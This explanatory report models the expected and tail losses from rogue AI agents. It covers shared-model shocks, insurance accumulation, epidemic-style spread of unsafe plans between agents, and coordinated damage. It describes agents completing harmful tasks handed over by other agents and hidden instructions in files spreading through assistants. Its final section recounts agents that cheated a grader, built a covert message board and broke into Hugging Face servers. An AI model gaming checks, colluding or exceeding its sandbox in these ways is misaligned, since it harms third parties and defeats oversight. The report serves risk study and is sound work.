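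Harm caused by systems working as intended doesn't belong in any of these rows. Srivastava treats it as a separate pathway. For example, a refund agent that correctly applies an unfair policy isn't rogue, because its operator authorised what it did. If the total is supposed to include such harm, it needs its own row rather than a higher rogue rate.

Splitting also leaves fewer incidents in each row from which to estimate its rate and damage. A row is small enough once its riskier agents are no more destructive than its safer ones, because the correlation r is then zero and further splitting won't change the total. So few incidents have been recorded so far that a forecaster may have to stop well before that point. Separating takeovers from errors, and agents that can move money or delete data from those that can't, probably removes more of the inaccuracy in the estimate than any finer division.

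## One fault that hits many agents at once

The sum of each agent's expected loss is the correct expected total even if the agents tend to fail together, but how much the total varies from year to year depends heavily on whether they fail together. The main danger is a common shock, a single cause that makes many agents fail at the same time.

A common shock requires something the agents share. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products build on, and the company behind it can change it for all of them at once. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on rules with nested exceptions and found that several results no longer held six weeks later under the same prompts and test software. GPT-5.4 had failed some of the cases in one set of 74 but now passed them all. That change was an improvement, but a defect could reach every user the same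 way.

Agents also share tools and platforms. Li describes Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that registered more than 770,000 of them within days of its launch in January 2026. Its owner had left a database key exposed, and anyone who found it could rewrite the posts that the agents were reading and acting on. Anthropic's three break-ins were also a small common shock, because they shared a configuration mistake.

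An outage at a cloud provider would usually stop agents rather than turn them rogue, although it could do both if it cut off the monitoring and left some agents running.

### Two populations with the same expected loss

Suppose that each of the million agents in the running example has an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue in a year. Suppose instead that a single defect has a 0.1% chance each year of turning all million rogue together, and that no agent goes rogue for any other reason. Each agent has the same 0.1% chance either way, so the expected loss is $10 million a year in both populations.

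| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | about $10 million | nothing |
| Standard deviation | $0.32 million | $316 million |
| One-in-1,000 year | about $11 million | $10 billion |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1% of years) | $10.8 million | $1 billion |

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 1%. The two figures in the table come from these calculations:

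- With independent failures, the yearly total roughly follows a bell curve, and the worst 1% of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. That gives $10 million + 2.67 × $0.316 million, or about $10.8 million.
- With a single shared defect, the worst 1% of 1,000 years is ten years. On average, one of them has a loss of $10 billion and the other nine have none, so the average is $1 billion.

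The population with the shared defect never causes exactly $1 billion in losses in a year. An operator who set aside that amount would have far too much in 999 years out of 1,000 and be $9 billion short in the remaining year.

### What a small correlation does

Real populations lie somewhere between these extremes. Let N be the number of agents, p the yearly rogue rate, D the damage per incident and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The variance of the total loss has two parts:

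- Each agent's loss has a variance of p(1 − p)D², so N agents contribute N p(1 − p)D².
- Each agent can be paired with N − 1 others, and these pairings add N(N − 1)ρ p(1 − p)D².

Together they give

variance of the total loss = N p(1 − p) D² [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a million agents and a ρ of 0.01, the bracket is about 10,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it rises by a factor of 100, from $0.32 million to about $32 million. A correlation of 0.01 means that if one agent goes rogue, the chance that any other given agent does so in the same year rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Even a correlation of one in a million would raise the standard deviation by 41%.

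The correlation still doesn't determine how bad the worst years are. Here are two populations that both have an expected loss of $10 million and a ρ of 0.01:

- In one year out of 11, a fault turns 1.1% of the agents rogue at a cost of about $110 million. The other years cost nothing. The expected shortfall is about $110 million.
- Nearly every year costs about $9.9 million, but once in 100,000 years all the agents fail and the loss is $10 billion. The expected shortfall is about $21 million.

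Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, offers a proof that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The evidence is fairly thin because 17 is a small count, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong on that problem.

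### A floor that more agents don't lower

Insurers like large numbers of customers because independent losses average out. Nagaraj and Lee prove, in what they number Theorem 2.4, that this stops working when the customers share a shock. They write the harm from agent k as

harm = a × M × B + ξ

B is 1 if the shock happens and 0 if it doesn't, M is the harm the shock does to an average agent, a is how exposed agent k is, and ξ is the harm that the agent does for reasons of its own. The theorem assumes that:

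- the shock happens with probability s in a year, and s is no larger than the share of years that count as the worst (1% here)
- the agents' own harms are independent of each other and of the shock, and follow one distribution with average μ and finite variance
- the average exposure approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

As agents are added, their own harms average out to μ. The shock doesn't average out, because it is the same event for everyone. What remains is a loss per agent of M + μ in a shock year and μ in any other year. All the shock years fall within the worst 1%, so the expected shortfall per agent approaches

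M × s / 1% + μ

while the expected loss per agent is only M × s + μ. In the population with the single shared defect, M is $10,000, s is 0.1% and μ is zero. The floor is therefore $1,000 per agent, compared with an expected loss of $10.

| Number of agents | Expected shortfall per agent, independent failures | Expected shortfall per agent, shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $148 | $1,000 |
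| 10,000 | $19 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $11 | $1,000 |

The floor can matter even if most losses come from other sources. If the shock accounts for only $1 of the $10 expected loss per agent, the floor is still $109.

The assumption about s is a minor limitation. If the shock happened more often than once in 100 years, all the worst years would be shock years and the floor would be M + μ, which is still above the expected loss unless the shock happens every year. A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the shared shock as given, so someone still has to estimate how likely it is and how many agents it would reach.

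For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee derive a second formula in which the shock's contribution to the floor is proportional to g × (1 − c). Here g is the share of agents exposed and c is the strength of prevention, meaning measures that remove or weaken the agent's ability to do the harm. Halving the exposed share therefore helps as much as preventing half of the extra harm. The formula leaves out detection because they assume it comes too late. Detection can still help with reversible harm, since an operator who quickly withdraws a bad update reduces M.

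### Does using different models help?

Running the agents on different models exposes fewer of them to any one fault. Suppose the million agents are split equally among ten unrelated models, each with its own 0.1% yearly chance of a defect that turns all its agents rogue. A single defect now costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion, but one occurs about once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, so the expected loss is still $10 million a year.

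The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years is therefore still about $1 billion. The benefit appears only in the average loss over the worst 0.1% of years, which falls from $10 billion to about $1 billion. With 100 unrelated models, the expected shortfall over the worst 1% would also fall, to about $148 million. Few operators could find 100 models worth using, let alone 100 unrelated ones.

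Current models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

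More recent tests find the same pattern in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, found a smaller effect. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if they failed independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives the usual range for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

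Some of this agreement may only show that certain questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted leaderboard data for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared or became slightly negative. But the result depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models no longer looked alike, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. Adding other companies' models brought the similarity back. The data therefore can't settle whether the models agree because they are alike or because the questions are hard.

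Why agents make the same mistake matters less for a loss estimate than for a theory of why models are alike. If a certain kind of invoice makes every agent pay the wrong supplier, the damage is the same whether the models share a flaw or the invoice is confusing. In either case, switching to another model wouldn't help much.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closer to testing agents at work. The researchers repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. They replaced the people with five coding-agent systems running 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test and were then run on a million random test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed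 independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. The worst trios failed 419 cases because two of their members shared a mistake. Voting is less useful when most systems share an error, as in the Colombian test. A vote among 15 models there scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

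An operator could also choose models that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how similarly two models write by how much space is saved by compressing their answers together instead of separately, after adjusting for which characters the answers contain. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is about half as much but still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead was almost no help in predicting shared errors.

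These studies all measure mistakes in answers or code, not how often agents go rogue. Rogue behaviour may vary more between models. In AISI's live runs, two of the seven models accounted for all ten cases of unsanctioned action, though the numbers are small. A shared weakness also becomes a common shock only if something triggers it in many agents at about the same time. If agents meet the same confusing invoice on different days over several years, the losses are spread out and operators have time to react. The studies are therefore better evidence of how far a shock could reach across models than of how often one will happen.

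### Separating agents that use different models

Different models also give little protection if they depend on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers who approve an action by majority vote. When all three received the same false evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of cases if they had the same model label and 96.8% if they had different ones. Giving them separate sources of evidence reduced the rate to 6.7%. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on failure rules written into the simulation, but the same logic applies to real agents that read one shared database.

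Staggering updates can also limit losses. If a defective update goes to 1% of the million agents first, it turns 10,000 of them rogue and costs $100 million, compared with $10 billion if it goes to all of them at once. This only works if the defect becomes apparent before the remaining agents get the update. A defect that stays dormant until a certain date could pass the trial and then affect all the agents.

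### Rogue rates measured in quiet years

The comparison so far has held the expected loss at $10 million and treated the 0.1% rogue rate as known. In practice someone has to measure it, and a common shock can make the measured rate much too low.

Suppose an analyst follows the population with the single shared defect for three years. There is a 99.7% chance that the defect doesn't appear and the analyst sees no rogue agents in 3 million agent-years. By the rule of three, the rogue rate would then seem to be at most one in a million per year, and the expected loss at most $10,000. The true expected loss is $10 million, a thousand times as much.

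The 3 million agent-years contain only three yearly chances for the shock to occur, so they can't be treated as independent. Three years without a shock are compatible with a shock probability as high as 63% a year. Showing that the probability is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a shock. Adding more agents wouldn't reduce that number, since they would all share the same years.

The error is harder to notice when agents also fail individually. If half the expected loss comes from individual failures and half from the shock, an analyst will see about 500 incidents in nearly every year and estimate an expected loss of $5 million. The steady count makes this estimate look reliable, but the correct figure is $10 million. Correlation leaves the expected loss unchanged only if each agent's rogue rate includes its share of the shock.

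The shock therefore needs its own row in the calculation:

expected loss = loss in quiet years + probability of the shock × loss if it happens

For the example just given, the expected loss is $5 million + 0.05% × $10 billion, or $10 million. The probability has to be estimated from something other than past losses, such as how many updates a model company releases and how often a serious defect gets through. This estimate will be rough. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% a year, the shock could add anywhere from $1 million to $100 million to the expected loss.

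Nagaraj and Lee prefer not to estimate the probability, because they consider these events too rare and changeable for anyone to calibrate a rate per agent. They propose defining the bad situations in advance and measuring how much harm the agents could do in each. This approach, borrowed from bank stress tests, would produce the $10 billion figure. That is probably the more trustworthy half of the calculation, but it doesn't give an expected loss without a probability.

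### How insurers handle accumulation

Insurers call the danger that one event leads to claims on many policies accumulation risk. For hurricanes, they limit it by spreading policies across regions. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports on a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that faults in widely used models may not be confined to one region. For example, a bakery in Spain and a law firm in Canada may be using the same model.

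The risk of many agents failing together can account for most of the price of insurance. Suppose one insurer covers all one million agents and must hold capital equal to the gap between its expected loss and its expected shortfall, at an invented cost of 5% a year. If failures are independent, the gap is about $0.84 million and holding the capital costs $42,000 a year. With the single shared defect, the gap is $990 million and the capital costs $49.5 million a year, almost five times the expected loss. That capital still wouldn't cover the losses in a year when the defect occurred.

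*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends that insurers treat a portfolio of agent policies as two parts, one with frequent small losses and one that resembles catastrophe cover. Insurers would map which model companies, cloud platforms and software connectors their customers depend on, then limit their exposure to each. They would also run stress tests like those the EU's insurance supervisor has developed for cyber risk. The paper is an engineering preprint and has no claims data to show how well these measures work for agents. Its main precedent is cyber insurance, which relied on scenarios and reinsurance as it grew, before insurers had long claims records.

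An insurer that covers 100,000 of the million agents would lose $1 billion to a shared defect if they all ran on one model. If it accepts at most 10,000 agents per model, a defect in one model costs it at most $100 million, provided that the others don't fail at the same time. Reinsurance could halve that loss. Under a quota-share contract, which Zhu recommends while data are scarce, a reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and of every loss. But a reinsurer that signs such contracts with many insurers may be exposed to the same model through all of them.

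How urgent this is remains a matter of opinion. In Insurance Times' *Dependencies on a small number of dominant providers*, a director at CyberCube, which models cyber risk, expects growing dependence on a few providers to make correlated losses more likely. Cyber specialists cited in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* think widespread catastrophic losses from AI are unlikely in the near term, partly because many companies still use agents only in limited or experimental ways.

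Insurers can also refuse the risk. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts that they may exclude more events that look like systemic failures. In the population with the single shared defect, agents never fail individually, so such an exclusion would leave the operator paying for a policy that covers none of the $10 million expected loss.

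## Failures that spread from one agent to another

When rogue agents turn other agents rogue, the number of incidents in a year depends on how fast the behaviour spreads and how soon somebody stops it. A faulty update, by contrast, reaches every agent directly from a single source.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the mathematics of epidemics to describe how failures spread from one agent to another. Wu, Ying and colleagues at Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, wrote it in response to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

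### The epidemic model

Wu and colleagues follow each agent through one session at a time:

1. An agent doing ordinary work goes rogue without any influence from another rogue agent. For example, it decides to obtain restricted answers instead of solving the problem it was given. This agent is a seed.
2. Other agents read what the seed has produced, in a message, a shared file or the output of a tool. They are now exposed but have done nothing wrong.
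3. Some of the exposed agents adopt the unsafe plan. They are now rogue too and can expose others.
4. Each rogue agent eventually stops, because it corrects itself or because somebody isolates or resets it.

Only the text an agent is working from changes, while the underlying model stays the same. A reset can therefore cure an agent, but the agent can go rogue again the next time it reads something harmful.

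The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of further agents that one rogue agent turns rogue before it stops:

R0 = contacts during the rogue period × chance of adoption

If a rogue agent contacts two other agents an hour and goes unnoticed for five hours, it makes 10 contacts. If 5% of those agents adopt its plan, R0, the average number of agents each rogue agent converts, is 0.5. Catching rogue agents in half the time would lower R0 to 0.25. If detection still took five hours but 20% of contacted agents adopted the plan, R0 would be 2.

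If R0 is below 1, each seed turns R0 agents rogue on average, those agents turn R0² more, and so on. The sum 1 + R0 + R0² + … equals 1 / (1 − R0), which gives

expected number of rogue agents = seeds / (1 − R0)

This formula assumes that rogue agents never run short of new agents to turn, which stops being true as R0 approaches 1. An equation that Nagaraj and Lee use for the spread of exposure can correct for a limited population. If g is the share of agents that are seeds and z is the share that end up rogue, then

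z = 1 − (1 − g) × e^(−R0 × z)

An agent avoids going rogue only if it isn't a seed (probability 1 − g) and no rogue agent converts it (probability e^(−R0 × z)). The table applies both formulas to the standing example, treating its 1,000 rogue agents as seeds.

| R0 | Rogue agents, simple formula | Expected loss | Rogue agents, limited population | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10 million | 1,000 | $10 million |
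| 0.5 | 2,000 | $20 million | 2,000 | $20 million |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | $100 million | 9,500 | $95 million |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | $1 billion | 35,500 | $355 million |
| 1.5 | no finite answer | | 584,000 | $5.8 billion |
| 2 | no finite answer | | 797,000 | $8.0 billion |

When R0 is above 1, the seeds make up so little of the total that one can drop g, which leaves z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). A large outbreak then reaches about 58% of the agents at an R0 of 1.5 and 80% at an R0 of 2. A single seed doesn't always start a large outbreak, because the first few contacts may all decline the plan. At an R0 of 1.5, a seed's chain dies out early 42% of the time. With 1,000 seeds a year, though, at least one large outbreak is practically certain.

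### Rogue rates that already include spread

The 1,000 rogue agents in the standing example count as seeds only if the 0.1% rate comes from agents that had no contact with rogue ones. If an operator instead found 1,000 rogue agents in the logs of a connected population with an R0 of 0.5, only about 500 would be seeds, and the rest would be agents that those seeds had turned. The expected loss of $10 million would already include the spread, so applying the multiplier would count it twice and give $20 million. At an R0 of 0.9, only 100 of the 1,000 would be seeds, and the same mistake would make the estimate ten times too high.

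Most published test rates come from agents working alone, although in AISI's live runs one agent influenced later ones.

### Taking over an unsafe task

Wu and colleagues tested one ingredient of R0, the chance of adoption, with a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20. It has 20 simulated scenarios, including paying refunds, handling medical data and shutting down a model. Each agent faced every scenario in three versions:

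- In the normal version, it received a legitimate task.
- In the direct version, it received a request for a harmful action.
- In the handoff version, it inherited a job in which a previous agent had accepted the same harmful request, gathered information and proposed the harmful action without carrying it out. The only new instruction was "Continue".

A modified model with weakened refusals wrote the histories for the handoff version. Wu and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if a protected log recorded the tested agent carrying out the forbidden action itself. They ran the benchmark on four main routes, each a model reached through a particular provider.

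| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Only one of the 80 normal tasks ended in harm. A model that seldom starts something harmful, and usually refuses direct requests to do so, may therefore still finish a harmful job that another agent has begun. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, which caused harm after a handoff but not after a direct request in nine scenarios, and did the reverse in none. For Qwen the corresponding counts were two and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each model attempted each version of a scenario only once.

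The proposed action seems to matter more than the rest of the history. When Wu and colleagues cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete action and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek did no harm in its 60 runs with shortened histories, but it ran out of time in 22 and left the job unresolved in the rest, so its result was not resistance. The share of runs without harm is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents recover.

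If the true chance of adoption were 40% to 95%, a rogue agent would need only 1.05 to 2.5 contacts to bring R0 to 1. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from these figures. The tested agents saw the unsafe history as an earlier part of their own session, which may influence them more than a message from an unfamiliar agent would. An agent that completes a harmful task also may not pass the plan on.

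### Hidden connections between agents

Agents can influence each other only if they have a way to communicate, and operators may not know that one exists. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. Some kept parallel tests separate, while others let them share a network, user accounts or a workspace. In one set-up, a program in one supposedly separate environment could read fresh data from another. Changing the network settings blocked this access.

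No AI models took part in this audit, and the researchers told the receiving program where to look. The audit therefore found paths that agents could use, but didn't show any agents using them. It also doesn't show how OpenAI's agents found one another. They could have done so through a hidden connection, shared task material or independent discovery.

Wu and colleagues say they did not measure how often agents become seeds in ordinary work, estimate R0, or observe a chain running through several agents. Twenty normal tasks are far too few to measure the seed rate, because a model with no harmful runs in those tasks could still have a true rate as high as 13.9%.

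### Experiments with several steps

Other researchers have observed failures spreading through chains of agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of personal assistants that had private memories and could not message one another, so they were connected only by the files their users exchanged. The researchers introduced one file containing a hidden instruction and counted how many assistants came to hold the attacker's goal in memory. Picking up the goal from the original file counts as one hop, picking it up from a file that the first assistant wrote counts as two, and so on.

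| Model | Assistants reached, groups of 3 to 12 | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Assistants reached, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

Each group of 30 assistants began with three infected files, and the longest chains reached eight hops. Assistants that received the goal early passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. From that start, the outbreak equation predicts that a goal with a reproduction number in that range would reach 57% to 85% of the group. The observed range was 60% to 100%, which is reasonably close for an equation meant for large populations.

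These reproduction numbers come from an engineered attack under favourable conditions. The attacker ran an outside service that restored the hidden instruction whenever an assistant sent it a file, so blocking unapproved connections would have stopped this version. Finding an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers stopped a search against another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost, before it had met its target. Some of the planted goals were harmless, such as a preference for Coca-Cola, so it would be wrong to count a $10,000 loss for every assistant reached.

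In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, and judged the risk "real but currently limited". In teams of six coding agents, an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, the idea usually did not spread to the rest of the team. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

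Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of up to 10 hops, in which agents met in pairs and kept only their files afterwards. Some ideas survived all 10 hops, but their content often drifted. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the computing infrastructure that the agents ran on. The number of agents passing on a message can therefore stay high while the harm per agent falls. In that case, multiplying the final number of agents by the harm done by an agent carrying the original message would overstate the loss.

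*AgentWorm* (2026) found that harmful instructions similarly became less effective over chains of up to five hops. When each agent rewrote the text in its own words, the instructions grew vaguer, each hop succeeded 74% of the time, and chains averaged 3.0 hops, compared with more than four when agents passed the text on unchanged. R0 depends on the number of agents each rogue agent contacts as well as the success rate per hop. At a 74% success rate, two contacts per rogue agent would give an R0 of about 1.5.

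### How connections between agents affect the total

Nagaraj and Lee place the agents in a network and define a branching ratio, the average number of connections per agent times the chance that a compromise crosses each one. This ratio plays the same role as R0 in epidemiology. Outbreaks stay small when it is below 1 and can reach a large fixed share of the population when it is above 1.

Splitting the population into isolated groups limits how far an outbreak from one seed can spread. At an R0 of 1.5, a large outbreak from one seed reaches about 583,000 of the million agents. With ten equal groups, it reaches at most about 58,000, and the loss falls from $5.8 billion to $580 million. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this limit applies to each seed separately. The running example has 1,000 seeds, or about 100 per group, so every group would have an outbreak and the total loss would still be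 $5.8 billion. To reduce that total, the groups have to be small enough that most contain no seed. With 10,000 groups of 100 agents, the total would fall to roughly 35,000 rogue agents and $350 million.

The isolation also has to cover every route. Nagaraj and Lee separate technical routes, such as shared passwords and tools, from persuasion, where a compromised agent sends another a request that looks authorised. In their example, the branching ratio is 0.8 for the technical routes and 0.4 for persuasion. An outbreak spreading by only one of these would die out, but together they give a ratio of 1.2. For the million agents, that raises the expected loss from about $50 million with the technical routes alone to more than $3 billion. The ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the compromise by both routes. If it can only persuade others, outbreaks still die out in this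 example.

When some agents are more easily influenced than others, R0 also depends on which agents contact each other. Suppose half the agents adopt an unsafe plan 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and each rogue agent makes 10 contacts. If contacts are spread evenly, R0 is 5 × 20% + 5 × 2% = 1.1. If agents contact only their own half, R0 is 2 in the more susceptible half and 0.2 in the other. Wu and colleagues handle such cases with a table that lists, for each type of rogue agent, how many agents of each type it turns rogue, and they calculate R0 from the whole table.

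A little experimental evidence suggests that the layout matters. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), a study of three agents that influenced each other's preferences, influence built up when all three were connected to one another and faded when they formed a chain. But denser networks usually carry more messages, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that the layout changes the volume of communication unless researchers hold it fixed. Some apparent effects of layout may therefore be effects of volume.

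Nagaraj and Lee also model spread over time as a self-exciting (Hawkes) process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The cascade again dies out if each incident triggers fewer than one more on average. Incidents that trigger others arrive in clusters, which makes the yearly total harder to predict. At an R0 of 0.9, the simple formula gives an average of 10,000 rogue agents a year with a standard deviation of about 1,000 agents, or $10 million in losses. If agents went rogue independently at the same average rate, the standard deviation would be about 100 agents, or $1 million.

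### Where agents differ from diseases

The formula for R0 assumes that every contact is equally likely to infect an agent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that an agent's chance of adopting a belief depends on how many other agents already hold it. They asked small language models whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and varied how many of ten peers had accepted it. As that number increased, the chance of acceptance stayed low at first and then rose steeply. A plausible forecast needed about three endorsements from experts to reach a 50% chance of acceptance, but more than nine from unreliable peers.

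Under such a rule, a lone seed may convince nobody even where a cluster of believers would convince everyone nearby, so no single R0 describes both situations. In groups of 30 agents, beliefs reached an average of 67% of the population when neighbours were also connected to each other, and 43% when connections were mostly random. Once a whole group held a belief, it kept that belief after Banerjee and Moghaddas removed the permanent believers that had started it. If harmful plans persist as these temperature forecasts did, isolating the seeds after most agents have adopted the plan would be too late. Nobody has tested this with larger models or harmful actions.

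An average R0 also hides large differences between agents. In the 30-agent groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of the assistants that the goal reached did not pass it on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Checking the most widely read files first would therefore prevent more spread than checking the same number at random. The damage can also depend on which agent is compromised. *HARP* (2026) found that compromising an agent that assesses risk does particular harm, because later agents treat its assessment as evidence.

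The outbreak equation counts each agent at most once, so it assumes that an agent that has gone rogue can't do so again. But an assistant whose memory has been wiped can pick up the same goal again from a file still in circulation. If each relapse costs another $10,000, the estimate of $5.8 billion at an R0 of 1.5 is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because an operator who saw thousands of agents go rogue would probably disconnect the rest long before 58% of all agents had failed. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) also cautions that a transmission probability measured in one setting may not hold after agents adapt.

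Researchers started all the measured chains by planting something, so the chains are better evidence about takeovers than about mistakes. In the earlier split by cause, 200 of the 1,000 rogue agents had been taken over and cost $40,000 each, and the other 800 cost $2 million in total. If only takeovers spread, with an R0 of 0.9 and the same damage each time, the 200 become 2,000 and cost $80 million. Adding the $2 million from the other 800 brings the total to $82 million. Wu and colleagues think an agent's own unsafe shortcut could spread in the same way, but nobody has measured an R0 for that.

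## Coordinated attacks and wider economic losses

In the running example, a rogue agent does $10,000 of damage whether it is the only one that year or one of a thousand. That may be reasonable for agents that make unrelated mistakes at different companies, but agents that work together can do more harm than the same agents working alone. The losses can also reach people who never dealt with an agent.

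### Damage that grows faster than the number of agents

Agents that cooperate can divide a job that would take one of them too long, and they can share what they find so that only one has to make each discovery. They can also overwhelm some targets that would withstand any single agent. For example, a website that copes with junk traffic from one source may collapse under traffic from a thousand.

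A simple formula for this effect is

damage = $10,000 × k^1.5

where k is the number of agents acting together. The exponent of 1.5 is invented. An exponent of 1 would mean that the agents gain nothing from each other, which is what multiplying the three numbers assumes. An exponent of 2 would mean, roughly, that damage grows with the number of pairs of agents. At 1.5, twice as many agents do 2.8 times as much damage.

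If all 1,000 rogue agents act together, they cause $316 million of damage instead of $10 million. If they form smaller groups that don't help each other, the total is lower.

| How the 1,000 rogue agents act | Damage per group | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 100 groups of 10 | $316,000 | $32 million |
| 10 groups of 100 | $10 million | $100 million |
| One group of 1,000 | $316 million | $316 million |

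Every row has the same number of rogue agents, so counting them can't show which total is right.

When agents cooperate, a common shock also raises the expected loss. When their losses simply add up, a shock makes bad years worse but doesn't change the expected loss. Suppose that 2,000 agents go rogue in half of all years and none in the other half. The average is still 1,000 a year, and at $10,000 each the expected loss is still $10 million. But if the 2,000 always act together, their damage under the formula is $894 million, so the expected loss is $447 million a year, compared with $316 million if exactly 1,000 acted together every year.

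The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large groups, because a victim can't lose more than it has. Damage can also grow more slowly than the number of agents. A thousand agents that all try to delete the same database destroy it only once, and with an exponent of 0.5 they would cause just $316,000 of damage. Estimating a real exponent would take records of attacks by groups of many sizes. The best-documented attack by a large group is the one on Hugging Face in July 2026.

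### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two accounts of the attack appeared in August. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The other account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR was not paid, but it had free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

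The events ran roughly as follows:

1. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were impossible, which nobody had intended.
2. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave notes for each other in a system for installing software. About 1,200 of them eventually used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
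3. The agents believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and they set out to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked.
4. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

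As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

The agents built on each other's work throughout. One found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them on the board. Another worked out how to make a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data, and others repeated the method and posted the credentials they obtained for the rest to use. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that the others could learn from. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. These figures are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis.

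A loss estimate needs a count, and the intrusion offers several.

| What to count | Number | Loss at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at Hugging Face | 1 | $10,000 |
| Agents in the attack | about 700 | $7 million |
| Agents on the message board | about 1,200 | $12 million |
| Recorded events | over 17,000 | over $170 million |

The last count comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even the count of one is debatable, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and misused another company's service.

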